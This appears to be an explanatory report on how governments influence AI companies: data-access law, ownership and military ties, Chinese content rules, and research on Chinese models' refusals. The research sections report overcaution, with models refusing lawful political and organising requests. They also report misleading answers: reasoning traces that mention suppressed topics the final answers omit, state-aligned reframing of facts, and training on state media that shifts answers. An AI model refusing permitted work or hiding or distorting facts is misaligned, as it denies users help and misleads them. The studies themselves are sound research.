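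A separate threat arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent supervision of data protection. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by Schrems's campaign group noyb, counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and argues that the whole structure has collapsed. Schrems was drafting a new challenge in August but had not filed it by mid-November.

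Louisa Klingvall, a European Commission official, told Duball's audience of privacy professionals that the ruling mainly affects the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. That is largely true of the FTC's role, but the reasoning in *Slaughter* may also make the review court look less secure, because the court is also part of the executive branch. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, had already called the framework politically fragile because it depends heavily on decisions in Washington.

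If Latombe wins, companies will find it harder to justify sending European chats to the United States. They might then move more logs to Frankfurt. But the judgment would not bind American courts, so US warrants would still cover those logs.

### What Microsoft could not guarantee

Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, testified under oath on 10 June 2025 to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without French agreement. He answered, "No, I can't guarantee that", according to Brussels Signal (2025), which quotes the inquiry's report.

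Carniaux added that Microsoft had never transferred French data to the US authorities in this way. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he said Microsoft examines each American request carefully and can refuse one that is legally unfounded, but must comply with a valid one. It must also ask the US authorities for permission before it tells the customer. The testimony therefore established that Microsoft has a legal duty to hand over data, not that it had done so. That duty had been clear since the CLOUD Act, though some headlines treated the testimony as a startling confession.

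The senators had reason to ask because France had put its Health Data Hub, a national collection of medical data for research, on Microsoft's cloud in 2019. The French Senate's *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails* called this "a clear error, if not a political mistake" and urged the government to move the data to a host not subject to foreign laws.

Deputies put a similar question to Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business on 13 May 2026, at a hearing chaired by Latombe. According to the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, testified that Microsoft had never disclosed data from European public authorities and had disclosed a private company's data once in the previous three years. Deputies repeatedly asked her whether Microsoft must obey an order once its appeals have failed, and she did not answer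 directly. Google's representative said the company cooperates when a judge orders it to, whether French, German or American.

Amazon's representative testified that the company had never given the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States, even in response to secret requests. Google gave only a range for the FISA demands it had received, 0 to 500, which is one of the broad bands that American law allows. Latombe reasonably wondered how another company could report an exact figure, and the hearing didn't resolve the question.

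The companies' best answer was technical. De Bilbao said that Microsoft can't supply readable data if only the customer holds the encryption keys, and Amazon described servers designed to keep its own staff out. These measures would protect the logs stored in Frankfurt better than the guests' new messages to the chatbot.

The server's location still matters, because German authorities can demand the data or seize the machine. But a French firm that rented space in the same building and gave no American company access to its systems would be much less exposed to a US warrant than the American provider.

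## How can a government influence an AI company without a legal order?

A government can often get what it wants from an AI company by asking. If the government is also the company's shareholder or customer, or issues its licences, managers have reasons to agree even when no law requires them to. Outsiders find this influence hard to study because informal requests leave no court file and don't appear in transparency reports.

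| State tie | What the government gains | What would show that it used the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held by a state fund | Votes, financial information, and the power to refuse more money | Board minutes, or a costly decision that suited only the state |
| Special management share | A director, and sometimes a veto | A recorded veto, or a director's account |
| Party committee | A person inside who can pass on requests | Internal documents or former employees' testimony |
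| Subsidised computing | The power to slow the company's research | Conditions attached to the subsidy |
| Military or police contract | Custom work from a supplier that wants to keep the business | A contract with the developer, or its staff working on site |
| Limits on staff travel | Knowledge kept at home, and a hold over individuals | Confiscated passports or refused exits |
| Officials or former officials on the board | Contacts, and directors who know what the government wants | Messages or votes that follow an official request |
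| Control of chips or licences | The power to delay a product | A licence that depends on an unrelated favour |

### Small stakes with special rights

A special management share, often called a golden share, is a small stake, typically 1 per cent, that gives a Chinese state body rights far beyond its size. In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund under China's internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance, which also makes the Doubao chatbot, says the stake has no bearing on its business outside China. That is formally correct, because the subsidiary holds the licences for ByteDance's Chinese apps, but a director there could still learn a good deal about the group.

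DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Founder Liang Wenfeng supplied about 20 billion yuan of that himself, despite earlier speculation that a state semiconductor fund would lead the round, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Most other investors had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and can't sell for five years.

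The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which Fortune (2026) calls one of the vehicles leading Beijing's efforts in AI. It bought its stake in DeepSeek directly, with voting rights and no lock-up, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed but could not verify (*China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*). EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* puts the fund's contribution at 1 billion yuan. At the 400 billion yuan valuation Jiang reports, this would buy about 0.25% of the company.

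The state fund's quarter of one per cent is too small to outvote anyone, so its exemption from handing its votes to a private manager is more interesting than the votes themselves. Tencent was reportedly considering investing ten times as much, and the battery maker CATL five times as much, and neither got these terms. DeepSeek may have wanted the state's goodwill or felt unable to refuse. Or the fund's own rules may simply prevent it from giving a private manager its votes.

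More state money followed in the autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports, based on company records, that a second investment vehicle holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 per cent of that vehicle's money, giving it an indirect interest of roughly 1.3 per cent. Researchers had linked this state-owned company's computer systems to DeepSeek's login page the year before. An entity under Citic Securities, part of a state-owned group, contributed about as much, and China Telecom also invested. If Liang manages this vehicle too, these investors may have a share of DeepSeek's profits without any say in its decisions. Nothing published so far describes a state investor changing what DeepSeek does.

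### Party committees and visiting officials

The Chinese Communist Party's rules call for a party organisation in any company that employs at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate it. By the party's count, about 73 per cent of private companies had one at the end of 2017. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In most private companies it has no such formal role and may mainly run study sessions and volunteering, but it still gives officials someone inside the company who can pass on a request or report on colleagues. That person is sometimes a senior manager.

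City governments also place people in companies. In 2019 Hangzhou announced that it would assign officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba, which has its headquarters there. Alibaba replied that the official would act as a bridge to the private sector and would not interfere in its operations. That may be true, but an official who helps a company with its permits also learns what it depends on.

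### Money, chips and passports

An annex to the House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report covers state support for Chinese AI developers. The committee argues that this support helps the leading developers bear heavy losses, and that cheap models are part of a plan to make other countries dependent. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

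Other analysts are less sure that the state deserves so much credit. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that government support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but was not the only cause and might not last. Luong does not settle whether China chose its open approach or adopted it in response to a shortage of advanced chips.

State support has also not made Chinese developers rich by American standards. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Start-ups have much less. Having less money probably increases the government's influence over these developers, because a company short of computing power has a strong reason to please whoever can supply it.

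In the best-reported case of informal pressure on a Chinese AI developer, the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the attempt failed and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training after a delay. If the account is right, DeepSeek followed official advice to its own detriment, which is much better evidence of influence than a recorded state shareholding.

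The House Select Committee on the CCP describes Beijing as forcing chip makers and software developers to coordinate. Chan points out that American export controls push Chinese developers in the same direction by making Nvidia's best chips hard to get. A developer that switches to Huawei chips may therefore be obeying Beijing, adapting to the export controls, or both.

A government can put pressure on individuals by limiting their travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such limits keep valuable knowledge in China and remind researchers that their freedom to travel depends on the state's approval.

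Observers can easily mistake a company's own decision for government influence. In July 2026, Chinese technology companies declined to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress, and observers took this as a sign of Beijing's new approach to technology diplomacy, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). But the delegation arrived just as the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models, so company lawyers might well have advised against the meeting without any prompting from Beijing.

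### Military customers

China's armed forces want commercial AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes procurement notices that the House committees collected. In October 2024 the military sought GLM models, made by the Beijing company Zhipu, for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers that could run Qwen and DeepSeek for a command system. A notice of 10 July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, and called for it to support "intelligent attack".

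The notices record what the military wanted to buy, and according to IANS the committees pointed to no real operation involving DeepSeek. The notices also don't show that any developer helped, because the military can download open-weight models like anyone else. A contract with DeepSeek, or evidence that its engineers had adapted a model for the military, would be a much stronger sign that the company helped.

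According to IANS, the committees say in the report's annex on Zhipu that people associated with a bureau of the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force visited the company's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understood the bureau's work to include cyber espionage, and had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies use that phrase for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not well corroborated.

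The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, and the visitors might have been anything from ordinary customers to partners in a secret project. The annexes on Zhipu and state support together fill only about two pages. A classified annex follows them, so the committees may have stronger evidence than they published. Zhipu appears not to have answered the claim about the visits.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, which means American suppliers need a licence to export controlled goods to it. The department said Zhipu's research was advancing China's military modernisation. Zhipu did answer this earlier accusation, saying that the decision had no factual basis. Officials can list a company if they have reasonable cause to believe that it acts against American security or foreign policy interests, and they needn't publish their evidence. The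 listing is therefore stronger evidence of what the US government believes about Zhipu than of what Zhipu has done.

The most serious official accusation against DeepSeek came in June 2025, when a senior State Department official who would not be named told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. According to *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*, a summary by OODA Loop, the official said this help went beyond public access to the models. The official also alleged that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus.

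If the official was right, the debate over what Chinese law compels companies to do matters less in DeepSeek's case, because the company helps anyway. The allegation goes beyond the procurement notices, since it concerns DeepSeek's own conduct. But the public has only the word of one anonymous official, whose government was in a trade dispute with China at the time. DeepSeek appears not to have replied. The allegation may rest on good intelligence and is a reason to investigate, but it isn't documented evidence.

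### American ties by the same standard

In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These contracts are better evidence of a military tie than anything published about DeepSeek, because they name the developers and the companies announced them. They give the Pentagon custom work and some influence over what the companies permit, although Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon shows that a supplier may refuse. The money is also modest for companies of this size. OpenAI, for example, had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and could afford to lose its contract.

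People also move between the government and the companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. Michael Kratsios went from Scale AI, which supplies training data, to run the White House science office in 2025. In June 2025, the US Army Reserve made four technology executives lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil. If DeepSeek's head of product had become an officer in the Chinese military, the House committees would surely have treated it as a major finding.

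None of this shows that Nakasone or Weil has passed users' data to the government or changed a product at its request. OpenAI said it appointed Nakasone for his expertise in cybersecurity, which is a sensible reason. A critic of DeepSeek who treats a state shareholder as evidence of spying should, to be consistent, treat a former NSA director on OpenAI's board the same way, though it would be better to treat neither as evidence of spying.

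The US government has also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel, a far larger share than China's AI fund reportedly holds in DeepSeek. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. Two months earlier it had acquired a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto some plant closures and a headquarters move. This arrangement closely resembles the Chinese one, although U.S. Steel is not a technology company.

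Export licences may give Washington more influence than shares do. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences to make the sales. No statute required the payment, but the government could have refused the licences, so the companies had good reason to accept.

### Money from the Gulf

A foreign government with no legal authority over an American AI company can still buy part of it. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and also chairs G42, the country's leading AI group. No one on the published list of shareholders in DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has such a direct personal link to a state's security services.

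An investor's rights depend on what it negotiates. When another Abu Dhabi state fund bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2024, the shares carried no voting rights. Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national-security grounds. In a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for accepting purely financial investment from the Gulf, but warned that the implicit promise of money in future rounds could give investors "some soft power". An investor without voting rights may still be able to discourage a company from criticising the investor's government, because the company expects to need more money later.

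American investment screening largely misses this kind of influence. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American company. Under a 2018 law, it can also review smaller investments in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions. Investors must notify CFIUS of some deals, for example when a fund largely owned by a foreign government buys at least 25 per cent of the voting rights in such a company. A Gulf fund that buys 2 per cent of OpenAI without any of those rights will usually fall outside the rules.

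Hosting an AI company's data centre gives a government more tangible influence than owning its shares. In May 2025 G42 announced a large computing campus in Abu Dhabi, where it would build the first part for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The UAE's police and courts have power over that site, whoever owns OpenAI's shares. If OpenAI keeps model weights or customers' conversations there, officials could in principle enter the building or pressure the local staff. Owning shares in OpenAI does not give MGX that access.

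The United States also has influence over G42. After American officials objected to G42's close links with Chinese technology companies, it agreed to remove Huawei's equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under an agreement the companies developed in consultation with both governments. G42 also needs American chips, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 processors, subject to security conditions. Because the United States can refuse the next shipment, it probably has more influence over G42 than Abu Dhabi has over OpenAI through its investments.

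### When does a tie amount to influence?

Nearly every large technology company has some tie to a state. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) examined 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and found that at least 88 (about one in ten) had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. That total includes both military bodies and companies that may only have done business with a sanctioned firm.

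Some ties matter very little. According to a CyberScoop article on the House China committee's 2025 report, DeepSeek belongs to a state-sponsored innovation corridor in Hangzhou. Start-ups all over the world take space or grants from public agencies that want to build a local tech industry, so DeepSeek's membership is little evidence of who makes its decisions.

A June 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that wide use of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage over foreign users "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026). This is plausible, because companies and customers often avoid offending a government before it asks for anything. But if inaction counts as influence, it is hard to say what evidence could count against the claim, and the same argument would apply to every country that uses American AI.

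A tie deserves more attention when the government can withdraw something that the company can't replace. OpenAI could do without a $200 million contract, but a Chinese start-up with no other source of chips might not survive losing access to them. It also matters whether the company can safely say no. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had halted what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of Ant Group, the payments company Ma controlled. Other founders will have noticed that the regulators did not need a shareholding or a party committee to do this.

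For a customer worried about data, a tie matters most if it extends to the systems that hold the data. China Mobile's indirect 1.3 per cent stake in DeepSeek doesn't let it read a Spanish guest's medical letter, but it might be able to if it also ran the servers.

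## Do governments shape what models say?

China's government sets rules on what a chatbot may say and checks models against them before the public can use them. Officials in India, the United States and elsewhere have complained to companies about particular answers or set political conditions on the AI their governments buy. Governments also influence models they have no power over, because developers train on text from the web, including a lot of text that governments publish.

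### Where a state's preferences can enter

Suppose an official wants a model to say nothing about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The developer could remove every mention of them from the training data. The model couldn't describe the killings unless someone supplied the information, but the developer would have to train it from scratch, at enormous cost. It would be cheaper to use post-training to teach the model to decline the question or give an approved answer. The developer could also leave the weights alone and add a filter to the running service or a line to the model's standing instructions.

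In *Position*, a paper on how censors could misuse AI safety methods, Ball and Hackemann (2026) rate changes to the training data as the deepest of these interventions and filters as the most superficial.

| Entry point | Cost to the developer | Does it travel with downloaded weights? | Can a new host undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Yes | Only by supplying what is missing |
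| Post-training | Moderate to high | Yes | Often, with further training |
| Filters and standing instructions | Low | No | No need, because the host never receives them |

In 2024, Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then saw a refusal replace it, probably because of a filter. Airbnb's copies of Alibaba's Qwen model have none of the filters on Alibaba's own service. Test results from a developer's app may therefore not apply to a downloaded copy, so a company should test the copy it intends to run.

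### What China requires

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also forbids obscenity and ethnic hatred and requires steps against discrimination. Parts of Article 4 resemble European law, but the ban on harming the nation's image differs because it could prohibit an accurate account of a famine.

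Under article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. The provider must also report users it finds using the service for illegal activities, and keep the records. Officials may therefore learn about a user's chats without having to demand them.

Article 17 covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes any popular chatbot. Providers must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), they must do this before release, and 238 services did so in 2024. Inspectors can also require a company to explain its training data and the rules it gives its data labellers. If a company refuses to correct a violation,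 regulators can suspend its service, which would hurt a developer like DeepSeek far more than a fine.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets numerical targets for developers. They must sample each source of training data, reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter everything they keep. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft the standard. CSET, which translated it, doubts how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers are competing so hard.

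The standard tells services to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. Its tests allow a model to refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of acceptable questions, so a developer can't comply by making its model refuse every question about China.

Companies prepare their models for these checks. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the regulator expects each developer to have 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers can train their models on a "mainstream values corpus" from the People's Daily, the party's newspaper.

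The Measures exempt research and any service that a company doesn't offer to the mainland public, so they don't require Alibaba to give Americans a version of Qwen that follows Chinese content rules. But training a second version costs money, and a developer might have to explain to Chinese officials why it had published a model that criticises Xi. The models that foreigners use have therefore probably had much of the training meant to satisfy the Chinese rules.

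### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and posts that Chinese censors had removed. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

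Some of the answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. Some of DeepSeek's inaccurate responses were ordinary mistakes, since the American models made such mistakes too.

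Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for information that DeepSeek's R1 model left out of its answers. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an outsider can compare the two. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics on which the Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article. The service returned an error or nothing for 12 topics, or 1.9 per cent. For another 72, about 11 per cent, the reasoning contained at least one of the topic's key words but the final answer contained none. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and history, and never with technology, the environment or 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

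Counting key words is a rough method because an answer can discuss a subject without using them. But the model's reasoning shows that it had usually understood the question in these cases, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why it answered about something else.

These two studies report refusal rates of 36 per cent and 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek, and both may be right. Pan and Xu counted replies in which the model politely said it could not answer as refusals, while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blank replies. They also asked about different subjects and worded their requests differently. A headline that DeepSeek "censors" a certain percentage of political questions therefore means little without the list of questions and the definition of a refusal.

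### Organising and criticising

A high refusal rate might mean only that a model is cautious about everything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this by making the same requests about different places, changing only the place names and the word for the government. They wrote 216 lawful, peaceful political requests on 18 subjects. A request about the minimum wage, for example, might concern Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, or the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. They sent the requests in English to ten models, and the table shows how often the models refused.

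| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small open-weight versions of Llama and Qwen | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, Moonshot's model, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it declined and directed the user to official channels. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution can't explain the difference.

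Half of the requests asked for help organising people, for instance in a strike or a petition drive. The other half asked for help with something a person could do alone, such as research or writing. The four large Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of requests to organise and 32.6 per cent of requests for help with solo tasks, a difference of 27 percentage points. They refused requests opposing the government only 15 points more often than requests supporting it. They refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, but 41.7 per cent of requests from someone who wanted to criticise it alone. When the subject was non-political, such as a charity book drive, they refused requests to organise only slightly more often than requests for help with solo tasks.

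Research on Chinese social media suggests a reason. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors left up a lot of harsh criticism but removed posts that could get people onto the streets. Complaints can help rulers by revealing which officials are corrupt and which policies people hate. Crowds are more dangerous to rulers than complaints. People who dislike a government often stay at home because they expect everyone else to, and a visible gathering can change that expectation. Even a loyal crowd shows people that they can assemble, and its demands may change later.

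The Chinese models follow this pattern, but less selectively than the human censors did. They refused over 40 per cent of requests for solitary criticism of the government, which pose little danger of this kind. They could evidently tell the difference, since three of the four models correctly labelled 95 per cent of the solitary criticism as not mobilising anyone when asked to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be cautious because letting through something forbidden would harm them more than an unnecessary refusal. Other possible explanations they consider are the training data and refusals that carry over from ordinary safety training.

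Asking in Chinese barely changed the models' tendency to refuse requests to organise, but it shrank the gap in refusals between requests about China and those about other countries by about 42 points. This was partly because the models more often gave vague or heavily qualified replies without openly refusing. Such replies made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English, so counting only refusals misses many cases in which a Chinese-speaking user got no help.

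### Is regulation the cause?

The American models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused nearly a quarter of the requests about China and almost none of the others, although no Chinese rule applied to them at the time. Perhaps their training leads them to refuse when an answer could endanger someone, such as a person organising a protest in Beijing, or perhaps they learned caution from text written under censorship. The study doesn't establish the cause, but it shows that a model can refuse requests about China more often without a legal order.

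Comparing Chinese models with American ones can't isolate the effect of regulation, because the two groups also differ in their training data, technical design and intended customers. The number of models is also small. Liu and colleagues compared 58 political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar harmfulness, and found that the gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 points larger for the political requests. They then reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models in every possible way. About a quarter of the arrangements produced a result at least as large, so the 18-point result could easily be due to chance. It disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

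Pan and Xu tried to rule out explanations other than regulation. If Chinese training data were entirely responsible, models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between countries. If Chinese developers built worse models, the gap between countries should also appear on less sensitive questions, but it narrowed considerably on 30 such questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Measures took effect, but it was developed at a university, which might equally explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu accept that none of this proves that regulation caused the refusals.

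The regulator has supplied better evidence of cause. Pan and Xu quote the Cyberspace Administration's public account of a campaign it ran from April to July 2025. The agency reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that 360 and another company had improved their blocking of "politically sensitive and pornographic content". The agency may have exaggerated its success, but it had no reason to invent the aim. Together with the written rules, the account shows that the state directs companies to restrict political content and that some have changed their systems in response. It doesn't show how much of an 86 per cent refusal rate is due to state direction.

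### Answers that replace refusals

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, studied nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, that can describe pictures. They showed the models 200 politically sensitive images, and in some tests named the subject without showing a picture. Two AI systems judged the 21,708 answers for "state-aligned framing", meaning an answer that favours the Chinese government's version of events over the documented facts. One model described a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

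The Chinese models did this in 12.9 per cent of answers and the other two in 4 per cent. All nine did it more often when the question was in Chinese. The difference between countries is uncertain. Its size depended on which AI judge scored the answers, and it was not statistically significant once the researchers treated each model as a single observation and corrected for multiple tests.

The change was clearer within Alibaba's Qwen series, where state-aligned framing rose from 4.8 to 33 per cent of answers over four generations, while refusals fell from 9 to 4.6 per cent. Unlike a refusal, a fluent answer with state-aligned framing gives users no warning that they should look elsewhere.

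Newer Qwen models also write answers about four times as long, which gives them more room to say something that fits the official line, and the versions differed in size and design. Three human experts agreed only moderately on what counts as framing, and the AI judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, so the true rates may be higher. Still, China's testing standard would encourage a change like this, because it penalises both forbidden answers and excessive refusals. A developer can satisfy both requirements by training its model to give an approved answer. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether Alibaba had done so.

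All nine models are open-weight, so the framing is probably in the weights. A host that retrains a model to remove the refusals could still leave the framing in place.

### State media in everyone's training data

A government can also influence a foreign company's model without contacting the company. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those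 sites would still collect most of the copies.

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers gave the developers' models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. Several versions of GPT and Claude completed between 3 and 10 per cent of the phrases word for word, which suggests that the text was in their training data.

Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to test whether such text changes a model's answers. After training on only 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did in almost 80 per cent of comparisons in Chinese. Ordinary Chinese web text had a smaller effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called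 China a democratic country.

This experiment shows cause and effect, though only in a small model with unusual training data. The evidence about commercial models is less direct. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75 per cent of the time, and saw no difference on questions about other subjects. The researchers found a similar pattern across 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of a particular language. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Other differences between those countries might explain part of this.

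The supply of text may be shifting further towards governments. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined publicly owned and state-run news outlets in web data used to train models. Among these outlets' English pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The jump since 2024 happened mainly because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web text. All these outlets together supplied only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, so the 93 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds.

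State media matter much more in languages with little text online, supplying 17.8 per cent of the data in Uyghur and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. Some of the Uyghur material may not be Chinese, since the researchers also count the US-funded Radio Free Asia as state media. Li and colleagues also found that when a model looks up articles before answering, giving it a country's state media shifts its answers on territorial disputes towards that country's claims. A company's search tool can therefore slant answers towards a government's view even if the model itself has no such slant.

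Nobody ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to train on Chinese propaganda, and Waight and colleagues think its effect on what models say has so far been unintentional. But now that their research has shown that propaganda can influence models this way, governments have a reason to try it deliberately.

### Washington's purchasing condition

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful about facts, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan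 judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in generated images, a fairly clear reference to Google's Gemini, which did this in early 2024. Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts. If an agency cancels a contract because the company violated the principles, the company pays to remove the model. In guidance from December 2025, the White House budget office asks companies mainly for documents, such as usage policies and summaries of how they trained and tested the model. The order allows exceptions for national-security systems.

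This rule governs content, but the government imposes it through contracts. Anthropic could reject the condition and lose only its federal customers, while DeepSeek can't reject the Chinese Measures and keep serving the Chinese public. American companies can also satisfy much of the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's instructions, but disclosure wouldn't make a forbidden answer lawful in China.

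A purchasing condition can still affect people who have no dealings with the government. Training a separate model for federal agencies is expensive, so a developer might apply the government's preferences to the version that everyone uses. The principles are also vague enough to give officials a lot of discretion, and the order's main example of dogma comes from the president's political opponents. A company that hopes for contracts or export licences might go further than the order requires. There seems to be no published before-and-after test of whether the order has changed any commercial model.

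American courts limit how far such conditions can go. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require health charities to adopt its position on prostitution as a condition of funding, because the requirement reached beyond the funded programme. An AI company could use that ruling to resist a demand to change its public chatbot, though a court might treat requirements for the product an agency buys differently.

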